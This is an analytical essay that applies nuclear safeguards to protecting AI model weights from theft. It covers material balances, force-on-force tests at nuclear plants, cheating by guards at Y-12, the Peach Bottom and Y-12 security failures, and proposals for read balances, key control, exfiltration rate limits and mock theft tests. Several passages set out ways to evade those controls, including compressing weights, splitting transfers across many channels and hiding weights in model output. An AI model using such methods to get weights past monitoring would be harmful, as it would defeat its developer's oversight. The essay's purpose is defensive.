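In a store of sealed containers, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other result means a container is missing or a record is wrong. A plant that dissolves plutonium or grinds it into powder has to measure the material instead of counting containers, so its MUF is rarely zero.

Here is one year at a hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel. The error column gives the standard deviation of each measurement:

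| | Measured amount | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 kg | 2 kg |
| Receipts | 800 kg | 2 kg |
| Shipments | 790 kg | 2 kg |
| Closing stock | 204 kg | 2 kg |

The MUF is 200 + 800 − 790 − 204 = 6 kg. If the four errors are independent, they combine to √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 kg. That is 0.5 per cent of the year's receipts, which matches the error the IAEA expects at plutonium fuel plants.

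### When a shortfall becomes significant

Under the usual test, described in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a MUF is statistically significant if it lies more than two, or sometimes three, standard deviations from zero. At this plant, those thresholds would be 8 kg and 12 kg, so a MUF of 6 kg is below both. If the closing stock had been 195 kg, the MUF would have been 15 kg and the operator would have had to investigate.

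With a threshold of two standard deviations, about one balance in 22 would fall outside it even without a theft, and the plant would have to look for plutonium that had never gone missing. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces false alarms to about one balance in 370 but makes real thefts easier to miss.

To judge how much a missed theft matters, the IAEA compares it with the amount that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This amount, called a significant quantity, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures come from safeguards, which are meant to detect diversion by states, but the same comparison applies to theft by an employee.

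Someone who stole 8 kg from the fuel plant over the year would have an even chance of passing the first test and about a five in six chance of passing the second. A theft of that size would be harder to detect at a larger plant. The IAEA expects an error of 1 per cent at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg a year, one standard deviation would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

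A yearly balance could also reveal a theft too late. The IAEA estimates that a state that had everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. More frequent balances would reveal a large, sudden theft sooner. They help less against a thief who takes half a kilogram a month, so analysts also add up the MUF over several periods to look for a steady drift.

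### Plutonium missing at Tokai and Sellafield

Japan's experience shows how large the gaps can get. In January 2003 the government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening in 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). In April it cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports. The revised shortfall was under 1 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted by then, but more than seven significant quantities.

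The ministry denied that anyone had removed plutonium. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA agreed that earlier measurements had been wrong and remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. The IAEA's conclusion is more persuasive than the ministry's denial because the agency had its own verification data to compare with the plant's. But the calculation error alone was 147 kg, about 18 significant quantities of 8 kg each, and accounts that can be wrong by that much would be weak evidence that nobody had taken 8 kg.

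Missing material sometimes turns out to be stuck in the equipment. In 1994 Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line at Tokai, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers dismantling an old fuel plant at Dounreay in Scotland found 2.29 kg of highly enriched uranium, some of it in ventilation ducts. These discoveries support the usual innocent explanation for a shortfall, but they also mean that a thief can count on managers to consider that explanation first.

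Sellafield has reported large differences too. The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK* reports 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for in 2003/04, an amount the UK Atomic Energy Authority considered normal for a plant of that type. ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* lists −38.172 kg for 2016/17. British figures use a minus sign for an apparent loss, the opposite of the IAEA's convention. ONR's *Nuclear materials balance* explains that a negative figure does not imply a real loss and that the balance is one of several indicators the regulator uses.

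The accounts helped reveal one real loss at Sellafield, although nobody had stolen anything. A pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked during three periods of work, the first beginning in July 2004. The gauge that should have shown liquid collecting on the floor below was stuck. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a gap between the material entering the plant in spent fuel and the material recovered from it alerted the operator, though rather slowly. The comparison worked because it did not depend on the gauge.

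### Using the accounts against insiders

Guards and fences do little to stop an employee who is allowed inside. The IAEA's guide 25-G therefore treats accounting for nuclear material as part of security, and much of the guide concerns employees who might falsify the accounts.

The guide recommends dividing each task between people who act independently. For example, one person weighs a container and another enters the result. The manager of the accounts should not answer to the departments that process the material. Accounting staff should need permission to access alarms and cameras, and security staff should need permission to see the accounts. Nobody should be able to change an entry without creating a permanent record of the change. The precautions should also cover the computer system's administrator.

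Many of the tricks that the IAEA wants operators to consider take advantage of how material is measured. A thief could take some plutonium powder and add something harmless to restore the weight, or swap the reference samples that staff use to check their instruments. Someone who collects samples for the laboratory could take slightly too much each time. Having a lot of poorly measured scrap at inventory time would also help a thief, because it would increase the error and make a larger shortfall look normal. The guide recommends limiting such material before the inventory starts.

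Operators should also consider every way out of the area, including drains, windows, ventilation ducts and waste. After an alarm or a credible claim of theft, they should be able to take an emergency inventory quickly, starting with the material a thief would want most. The inventory would show whether a numbered container was missing.

### Why the balance stays at zero

Suppose a developer starts the month with four copies of Alder's weights, makes two more, deletes one and finds five at the end. The balance is 4 + 2 − 1 − 5 = 0. If someone had sent another copy abroad halfway through the month, all four numbers would be the same. The equation works for nuclear material because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once. Since weights can be copied without removing the original, better measurement would not reveal the extra copy.

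Governments have long had to keep track of copies of secret documents. Under the NISPOM, contractors still number each copy of a Top Secret document, use receipts when it changes hands, take an inventory every year and record its destruction. This works well for paper because investigators who find a stray copy can use its number to identify the last person who signed for it, and the next inventory will reveal if a copy is missing.

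A thief with a photocopier or a camera could always defeat the system, but had to copy documents page by page. Digital files removed most of that obstacle. Computers also make unnumbered copies whenever someone emails, opens or backs up a file. When Edward Snowden copied files from the NSA, the originals stayed in place, so an inventory would have found nothing missing.

Numbering copies could still be somewhat useful for weights. A developer could make changes to the weights in each copy, too small to affect the model's answers, so that it could tell which copy a leaked file came from. This would help identify an employee who posted the weights online. It would rarely catch a foreign intelligence service, which would keep its copy secret and could make further small changes to hide the mark.

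### A register of authorised copies

Developers should still know where their own copies are. A RAND list of security controls for weights includes a central inventory of production models, along with storage on secure servers instead of local devices. An inventory of only production models would omit a copy saved near the end of training, which could be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The list also includes regular backups, each of which is another copy to track.

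A more complete register would cover every file from which someone could rebuild the model. One entry for Alder might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Copy | No. 41, compressed from no. 12 |
| Location | Rented data centre, storage cluster B |
| Person responsible | A named engineer on the serving team |
| Purpose and approval | Answering customers; two named approvers |
| Encryption key | No. 41, used for no other copy |
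| Expiry | 30 June, when the key is destroyed |

Inspectors could use the register to find forgotten copies, which are probably more common than stolen ones and easier to steal than the copies people look after. They would have to search more thoroughly than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA works out how many containers to check with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the risk the inspectors will accept of missing the theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty. If a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. For a 90 per cent chance (β = 0.1) of finding at least one of the emptied cans, the inspectors need to check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 cans.

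A thief needs only one unauthorised copy of the weights, so D is 1. An inspector looking for that copy among 200 servers would have to check 180 of them to have the same 90 per cent chance of finding it. Because sampling saves so little work, the developer should run an automatic search of all its storage, and the inspector should test the search by hiding a dummy file. Even a perfect search would miss a copy that had already been moved off the developer's storage.

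### Counting reads instead of copies

Although a theft does not change the number of authorised copies, the thief has to read the weights from somewhere. A developer could therefore balance reads. Suppose Alder's file is one terabyte and the register shows 212 approved loads in March. The storage system should have sent out 212 terabytes. If its counter shows 213, someone may have read the file one more time than they should have:

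Unexplained reads = data read from storage − (approved loads × file size)

This balance has errors too, because machines crash halfway through loading a file and start again. But the system can record each restart, while a plutonium plant has no record of the dust left in its glove boxes, so the unexplained amount should be much smaller than at the plant. The counter and the list of approvals should be on separate systems with separate administrators, in line with the IAEA's advice on dividing tasks. Otherwise a single administrator could steal the file and change both figures to hide the theft.

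The main weakness is that a thief could wait for an approved load and then copy the weights from the memory of the machine that received them, without the storage counter recording anything unusual.

### Control of the keys

Encryption reduces the number of things a developer has to watch. If every stored copy is encrypted, a thief who takes the file but not the key cannot use it. The developer can keep its keys in a tamper-resistant device that releases them only to approved machines and records each release. If each copy had a different key, one stolen key would expose only one copy. The release log would also narrow down where the leak happened, as small balance areas do at a nuclear plant.

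Encryption keys also solve the problem of proving destruction. It is hard to be sure that every backup of a file is gone, but encrypted backups are useless once their only key is destroyed. The inspector can then check the one device that held the key instead of hundreds of drives.

However, a key is typically only 256 bits long, so someone could send it out of the building in a fraction of a second, even over a very slow connection. The machines that run the model also have to decrypt the weights to use them. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND suggests for other staff may not stop the people who maintain those machines from copying the weights, so an inspector should examine the maintainers' access first.

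### Limiting the data that leaves

If all these measures fail, the thief still has to get a very large file out. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at ten gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but it did not give the rate. No leading developer appears to publish this rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether a theft would take minutes or months. Publishing the rate would do little harm, since a thief inside the network could measure it anyway.

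The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about these limits, and the case against them is partly right. The first difficulty is compression. A thief who stores each number less precisely can often shrink a model to a quarter of its size without losing much of its ability. A small model trained on the large one's answers, like the hypothetical Cedar, is smaller still:

| File | 10 gigabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
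|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Compressed, 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |
| Cedar, 30 gigabytes | 24 seconds | 40 minutes | 3 days |

At the lowest speed, the security team still has more than three weeks to notice, even with compression. With Cedar, the team has a weekend, so small but dangerous models need tighter limits than large ones.

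A thief could also use many channels at once. Ten connections, each limited to one megabit per second, would carry the terabyte out in just over nine days. The limit therefore has to apply to total outgoing traffic, at a boundary that all of it must cross. An inspector should ask about software updates, error reports, off-site backups and remote repair connections, which are possible exit routes like the drains and ventilation ducts of a nuclear facility. Drives can be carried out by hand, so they need a physical check at the door.

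A developer with a legitimate need to move Alder to a new data centre can't wait 93 days, so it will need an exception, which a thief would try to use. The developer could open a fast connection for a few hours with two people's approval, or send encrypted drives and release the key after they arrive.

The hardest objection is that the text a model sends to customers can be large enough to hide its weights. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical chatbot, also has weights of one terabyte and sends out 500 billion fragments of text a day, at about four bytes each. That is two terabytes a day, or 185 megabits per second, enough to carry the weights out twice a day. A thief who hid them in 1 per cent of the traffic would finish in 50 days. The developer then has the same problem as the operator of a large reprocessing plant, which handles so much material that a dangerous amount is a small fraction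 of the total.

A developer can count its traffic much more accurately than a plant can weigh plutonium. It could send all answers through a gateway that passes only text, then compare the volume leaving with the volume billed to customers. An unexplained 20 gigabytes a day should stand out. A thief who could make the model hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers would evade this check, though the theft would probably be slow and require control of the serving machines.

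None of this would protect a developer's research ideas, which take up far less data than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A few stolen ideas could therefore save a rival a lot of money.

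## Testing nuclear guards with mock attacks

Accounts may reveal that material is missing, but neither they nor a security plan can show whether anyone would have stopped the thief. An inspector can confirm that a nuclear site has the guards, alarms and training listed in its plan, but not that the guards would arrive in time and win. The NRC tests this with mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. American plants failed almost half of the early exercises and now fail few. However, some guards at a weapons plant saw the attack plans in advance. AI developers could run a similar test with a dummy file, and could make it more of a surprise than a nuclear plant can.

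### Plants that failed with notice

The NRC began its first regular programme of mock attacks in 1991. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that at 27 of them the attackers did enough simulated damage to cause a meltdown. Lyman adds that the owners had strengthened their security before the tests. He works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC.

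Plants do much better now, but NRC staff reported in a 2026 background paper that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot easily see in security plans. In some exercises, for example, inspectors advised guards on how to move and identify targets without shooting each other.

### Detection, delay and response

The standard model multiplies the probability that guards arrive in time by the probability that they win the fight. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text from Sandia National Laboratories, calls these the probabilities of interruption and neutralisation, and their product the system's effectiveness.

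An alarm contributes to interruption only if the attackers still need more time than the guards do. The last alarm on a route that meets this condition is the critical detection point. Suppose that guards at an invented site need six minutes to respond, and that thieves must pass four layers:

| Layer | Chance of detecting the thieves | Time the thieves still need |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 50% | 11 minutes |
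| Building door | 60% | 8 minutes |
| Inner door | 70% | 5 minutes |
| Vault | 90% | 3 minutes |

The building door is the critical detection point. If the sensors work independently, the thieves have a 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, chance of getting past the first two undetected, so the probability of interruption is 80 per cent. If the guards would win 85 per cent of the fights, the system's effectiveness is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 per cent.

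A better sensor on the vault would add nothing, because its alarm comes too late. If the guards could respond in four minutes, the inner door's alarm would also come in time. The probability of interruption would rise to 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 94 per cent, and effectiveness to 80 per cent. Two more minutes of delay at the vault would have the same effect.

The thieves may also have a choice of routes. If a loading bay takes as long to get through but has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting them, the chance of interrupting them on that route is 60 per cent and effectiveness is 51 per cent. The analyst gives the whole site the score of its weakest route, so the owner should improve the loading bay first.

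This arithmetic is more useful for deciding where to spend money than for predicting who would win. The course multiplied the result for a route by a crude estimate of the chance of winning the fight only because it was short of time, and its own slides call this method "now-discredited". The two probabilities depend on the same details. If a diversion sends half the guards to the wrong building, for instance, the rest may still arrive in time but lose. American nuclear sites therefore estimate the chance of winning from simulations and live exercises of particular scenarios. A training module from ORNL, another government laboratory, grades each step from "very low" to "very high" instead of giving it a percentage.

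### How an exercise works

Congress made the exercises mandatory in 2005. The law, quoted in King's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations with mock attacks "not less often than once every 3 years". The attacks must simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and the NRC must reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the result.

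Until the NRC began changing the programme in 2026, inspectors spent two separate weeks on site, with a two-week gap between them. In the first week, they toured the plant, studied its defences and played through attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. At a power plant, the mock attackers aim for a "target set", a minimum combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. At a fuel plant with Category I material, they may try to steal the material instead.

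During the gap, the mock attackers rehearsed and the plant prepared instructions for the controllers, who keep the exercise safe and decide who has been hit. The plant could also object that a scenario was unrealistic or went beyond the design basis threat. The attacks took place in the second week, with laser equipment in place of bullets. The plant's normal guard force stayed on duty throughout, while a second force took part in the exercise. Only the attackers and the inspection team knew the target, according to a blog post by the NRC (2013).

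Afterwards everyone discussed what had happened, and the inspectors rated the exercise. They called it effective if the guards protected the target set, marginal if they saved part of it, and ineffective if they failed. They called it indeterminate if something, such as a controller's mistake, had distorted it too much to judge. The plant had to put temporary protection in place where a serious weakness required it, and then make a lasting repair.

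### Recent results

In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held 33 exercises in 18 inspections. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Bad weather stopped two more, and the government shutdown stopped another. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with between zero and two each year.

However, one or two exercises are a small sample. Guards who would stop the attackers 80 per cent of the time have a 64 per cent chance of winning two exercises in a row, so a site with a fairly weak defence can pass. The national total is better evidence than any one site's result.

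The NRC rated all eight failures "green", its lowest level of significance. That is surprisingly mild for a failure to protect a reactor from simulated sabotage, even if the plant corrected the weakness promptly and artificial conditions contributed to the result. The public version of the annual report gives totals but no details of each failure. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the schedule and the sites are also sensitive.

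### Guards who had seen the attack plans

On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, faced four mock attacks. The Department of Energy, which owns Y-12, runs its own tests. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose two decisively, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two participating guards had viewed the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this affected their actions. The inspectors concluded that the results were "tainted" and that nobody should rely on them. An executive at Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, denied any wrongdoing and argued in The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* that nobody would have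 objected if the guards had lost. That is probably true, but a rigged win was more harmful because the department wanted to use the results to plan the site's security.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge, the complex that includes Y-12. Several described cheating dating back to the mid-1980s, under various contractors. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, or had swapped in the best guards for the day. Some guards had allegedly disabled the laser sensors that recorded when they were shot. Two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. The inspectors found no documents to settle the matter, but they considered the testimony compelling.

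Wackenhut had both helped plan the tests and taken part in them. The inspectors recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement, add controls on advance information and consider the findings when setting the company's fee. The department agreed. Wackenhut had already changed one procedure so that exercises began with guards wherever they were at a chosen moment, which made it harder to keep extra people ready.

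These reforms did not end the problem. In August 2012, when inspectors came to Y-12 after an intrusion there, the answers to a written test for guards reached the guard company, by then called WSI Oak Ridge. The inspectors had to postpone and rewrite the test. The company's supervisors claimed not to have noticed the heading that identified the document as a test key. Oak Ridge Today reports that Friedman (2012), in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, did not believe them.

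### One company on both sides

A similar conflict arose at commercial power plants in June 2004, when the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for NRC exercises. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the plants. The watchdog group POGO called the arrangement "a blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut's attackers could go easy on the company's own guards, and an NRC official wondered whether they might try harder at plants that its competitors guarded.

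The industry made three promises. The head of the mock attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive rather than to the manager of the guards, the attackers would come from all nuclear sites, and none would attack their home plant. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (Rivera, Raspa and Mulley, 2006), an inquiry by the NRC's inspector general, judged these steps reasonable but found that they could not guarantee the attackers' separation from the guards. The promises were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. In March 2006 the head of the mock attackers moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

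The inquiry also found that the NRC had sent out the schedule of exercises long before some recipients needed it. But the inquiry's investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. The NRC had people follow the attackers throughout each exercise. It also compared how long the guards took to move with how long it expected them to take, so a guard who arrived suspiciously early would have stood out.

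The arrangement was still an improvement on the one before 2001. Lyman recalls that the NRC provided the attackers then, but Rivera and colleagues found that the industry did, sometimes using guards from the plant being tested. If the second account is right, the guards in some of the 27 failures may have lost to their own colleagues.

The industry still supplies the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one force, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. NRC staff list three protections against bias: the attackers are independent of the plant, the NRC provides standard laser equipment, and the NRC writes the scenarios.

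### Plants will run their own tests

All three protections are now at risk. Since January 2026 the NRC has run one exercise at each plant every three years, instead of two, and has observed a second run by the plant. In February its staff proposed returning to two NRC-run exercises, because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack. They also proposed letting plants write the detailed scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and no longer rating exercises as effective or ineffective.

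The commissioners accepted the last two ideas in April but kept the single exercise. They also decided that after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC's role would be limited to observing one exercise that each plant conducts. Safford records that staff must explain by June 2028 how the change will work, including how to limit problems caused by the move away from the NRC's laser equipment and mock attackers. In June the NRC (2026) issued a new inspection procedure for the exercises.

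Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said the NRC would still choose the target, and that plants know their own buildings best and would make the scenarios more realistic. He also said dropping the labels would encourage both sides to learn instead of worrying about who won. Lyman replied that the industry proposed much the same system before September 2001. He called the decision legally dubious because Congress told the NRC itself to conduct the evaluations.

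Because the design basis threat includes help from an insider who would also know the buildings, Groom's point about realism is a good reason to let plants contribute to scenarios, but not to let them run the whole test. The NRC's staff had warned that even the smaller changes could raise doubts about independence and make plants seem less accountable for correcting faults. Dropping the labels also means the annual report can no longer include a count of failures, so Congress and the public will find it much harder to tell whether tests run by the plants are easier to pass.

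### A mock theft of weights

The same model works for data, though its terms need new meanings:

| Term | At a nuclear store | For model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor or guard notices an intruder | Monitoring or a person notices an unusual read or transfer |
| Delay | Barriers slow the thieves | Limits on outgoing data slow the copy |
| Interruption | Guards arrive before the thieves finish | Staff or software act before a usable copy has left |
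| Neutralisation | Guards win the fight | The action closes every route the thief is using |

Suppose someone starts sending out the weights of Alder, the hypothetical Category I model, and the transfer would take 22 hours. An automatic alarm has a 70 per cent chance of detecting it after two hours. If the alarm fails, a daily check of the logs has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it after 20 hours. The security team needs four hours to confirm an alert and cut the connection, so the daily check comes too late and the probability of interruption is 70 per cent. If cutting the connection closes every route 90 per cent of the time, effectiveness is 90 per cent of 70 per cent, or 63 per cent.

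If the team could respond in one hour, the daily check would count as well. Interruption would rise to 1 − (0.3 × 0.1) = 97 per cent, and effectiveness to 87 per cent. The developer would not need to buy a better alarm or slow legitimate traffic.

These percentages are harder to estimate for software than for a steel door. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a request for technical ideas, lists better detection of data theft inside AI computing clusters among the areas that need work. *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology* (DePoy, Phelan and colleagues, 2006) extended the model to combined physical and computer attacks, and allowed for a site that recovers before an attack has serious consequences. Unlike a water company that can repair a pump, a developer cannot recall stolen weights, so its security depends almost entirely on interrupting the theft.

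A test must therefore include the people who respond. Testers who only look for flaws can report that they reached the weights, but not whether anyone would have stopped the copying. An engineer who sees an alert at three on a Sunday morning might phone a sleeping manager before cutting the connection, because doing so would also cut off paying customers. The decision could take three hours, even if the written procedure allows 15 minutes. Testers could safely measure the response by sending out a dummy file the same size as the weights and recording when the first alert appeared, when someone understood it and when the transfer stopped.

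A surprise test would be easier to arrange at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. In 2006 the NRC gave plants ten weeks' notice, partly for safety, because their guards carry real weapons. Transferring data poses no such danger. The regulator could tell a few executives that a test would take place within the next six months, and everyone else could find out afterward. A few briefed controllers would watch for a genuine attack and step in before the response team shut down something vital.

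The regulator should choose and pay the testers. A consultancy that also sells defences to developers would have the same conflict of interest as Wackenhut, since a bad result for a client would reflect on its own work and a harsh result for another developer might win it a customer. The testers also have to be skilled enough. In trials in 2003, the NRC found that its mock attackers did not always fight as well as a credible enemy would. If the main threat to weights is a foreign intelligence service, defeating two consultants over a fortnight is weak evidence that a developer is secure. The published result should include how many testers took part and how long they had.

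Groom's worry about a win-or-lose mentality would apply to developers too. A regulator could reduce this problem by recording every failure but penalising only developers that leave the fault unrepaired or interfere with the test. To catch interference, the regulator should write down the result it expects before the test. The manager at Y-12 became suspicious only because a computer had predicted that the guards would lose.

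## Security breaches at sites under inspection

A real breach can expose a weakness that nobody was checking, including the people who plan mock attacks. Three American cases have left a useful public record. Protesters reached a uranium store in 2012, guards slept at a nuclear power plant in 2007, and hackers stole Navy data from a contractor in 2018. In all three, the government had relied largely on companies' own accounts of their security, and those accounts were wrong or missing.

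### Protesters at the Y-12 uranium store

Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12, the weapons plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that holds most of the US stock of highly enriched uranium. According to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, they sang and chanted there until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later. They defaced the outside of the building but did not get in.

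Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, and its alarms went off. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded. One silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera, against site policy, and missed the protesters even though they appeared in the picture. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive up noticed the protesters only when they came over to surrender, then let them take things out of their backpacks.

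A senior official told the inspectors that false alarms may have made the guards complacent. Suppose a fence sets off 50 false alarms a night and one real alarm in ten years. A guard who ignored every alarm would be wrong about once in 182,500 alarms.

The guards should have been able to check the place where the protesters got in quickly with a fixed camera, but it had been out of order for about six months. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" instead of "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras critical, and the Energy Department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. Another device at Y-12 had a fault that nobody had noticed, because testers checked only that it was sending a signal. The inspectors thought that, fully working, it would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security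 zone.

Managers knew that a lot of equipment was broken, as contractor and federal officials received a list of it every day, but nobody worked out what the faults meant in combination. A list of five broken cameras is the same length whether they are on different sides of a building, where each may have a working one nearby, or all on the same side, where they leave a way in.

Federal officials tolerated the faults because they believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractor had identified the faults and put substitutes in place, such as sending an officer to look when an alarm sounded. On the night of the break-in, nobody sent an officer promptly. One federal official said they had instructions not to evaluate "how" the contractors worked, only to make sure the mission was accomplished. This approach resembles Britain's outcome-focused regulation, except that nobody tested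 whether the substitutes achieved the outcome.

Budget cuts and new spending both weakened the site's security. When the government told the site to plan for less security money, the guard company ended its nightly interior patrols. An $85 million improvement programme moved maintenance workers from repairs to installing new equipment.

Y-12's high ratings reflected none of this. Headquarters based the ratings on quarterly reports from the site office, and the site office based its reports on the contractors' self-assessments. A government review in May 2012 had also found a high probability of detecting intruders. That fairly described the alarms, but the review did not cover the guards who had to respond to them.

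Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in, though one camera failed again within days of its repair. The site also added barriers and put the guards under the contractor that already managed the security equipment. The officer who had responded to the alarm lost his job. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* argues that he was the only person who did his job. The inspectors were much more critical of his conduct, but he was not responsible for a camera being out for six months. According to POGO, the inspector general later criticised the security overhaul as well.

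### Sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC's resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear power plant that Exelon owned and Wackenhut guarded. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the letter alleged that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer. Colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. The letter also said that Exelon and the NRC already knew, and that guards were afraid to complain. The former manager suggested a covert investigation, with cameras in the guard towers and in the "ready room", where guards waited between duties.

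The NRC's regional office decided that the letter raised no immediate safety issue, partly because the office had failed to substantiate similar complaints in 2005. The author had asked the NRC not to get in touch and not to tell Exelon about the letter. The office complied, but it sent Exelon the main allegations and asked the company to investigate. Under NRC guidance, staff should not refer allegations against a company's management to that company, and two of the three allegations concerned Exelon's management. NRC inspectors began a security inspection at the plant on 30 April, the day of the referral, but did not look for sleeping guards.

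The referral left out the two most useful details, that guards woke each other for radio checks and that the ready room was worth watching. Exelon's investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none from the team that was later filmed. They never visited the ready room, and they reported that they could not substantiate the allegations.

An NRC security inspector who reviewed Exelon's reply thought that random radio checks were the only feasible way to catch a sleeping guard. The inspector found the reply reasonable, even though the letter had explained how guards got around radio checks. The NRC closed the case in August.

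On 10 September, a television reporter told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards. He gave fewer details than the letter had, but the regional office met the same day and treated the matter as potentially significant. A guard had filmed ten colleagues on four occasions between March and August. The ready room was locked, which prevented surprise checks, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

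One NRC engineer, defending the original decision, asked how many times the agency should review the same unsubstantiated allegations. The answer depends on how likely each review was to uncover the truth. If there is initially an even chance that guards are sleeping, and investigators have a 10 per cent chance of catching them each time if they are, then after three investigations find nothing, the chance that guards are sleeping is still 42 per cent. If investigators have an 80 per cent chance of catching them each time, the chance that guards are sleeping falls to under 1 per cent.

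More interviews might not have helped, because guards from the filmed team denied knowing about the problem even after the video appeared. Contacting the letter's author probably would have helped, since he told the inspector general that he could have named guards who would confirm the allegation. He also said he had been curious whether the NRC would contact him despite his request not to be contacted.

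AP reported that Exelon dismissed Wackenhut within weeks of the reporter's call. The resident inspectors began inspecting frequently and unannounced, by day and night. The NRC (2008) told two senators in a letter that it had also sent a bulletin to plant operators and reviewed how it handled inspections and allegations. The NRC's chairman told local journalists, "The NRC missed it and the plant missed it" (Daily Record/Sunday News, *Agency missed sleeping guards*, 2008).

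POGO objected to the NRC letting companies investigate their own management failures at all. NRC staff replied, in effect, that they had too few people to check everything themselves. That is a fair reason to refer a complaint about a broken lock to the company, but complaints about management are few enough and serious enough that the NRC should investigate them.

### Navy data on an unclassified network

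In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* (2018) reported that the hackers took plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile, sensor data and information about cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms. Investigators attributed the theft to China's Ministry of State Security. The stolen data was about two-fifths the size of Kimi K3's weights, so the size of a weights file would not by itself stop a capable intelligence service from stealing it.

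The company kept the data on its unclassified network. Officials told the newspaper that the material would count as classified once combined, which suggests that the individual files did not. DCSA's reviews focus on classified information, so a contractor could pass one while keeping a collection like this on a network the inspectors barely examined. Officials did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check whether that happened here.

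When the theft happened, no agency was responsible for checking such networks. The Defense Department gave DCSA the lead in overseeing this kind of information later, in May 2018, but DCSA had not started by February 2019, according to DoD OIG. Until then the department depended on companies to report their own breaches. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents. That is a small number for an industry in which more than 12,000 companies held contracts worth at least $1 million, although not all of them held sensitive information.

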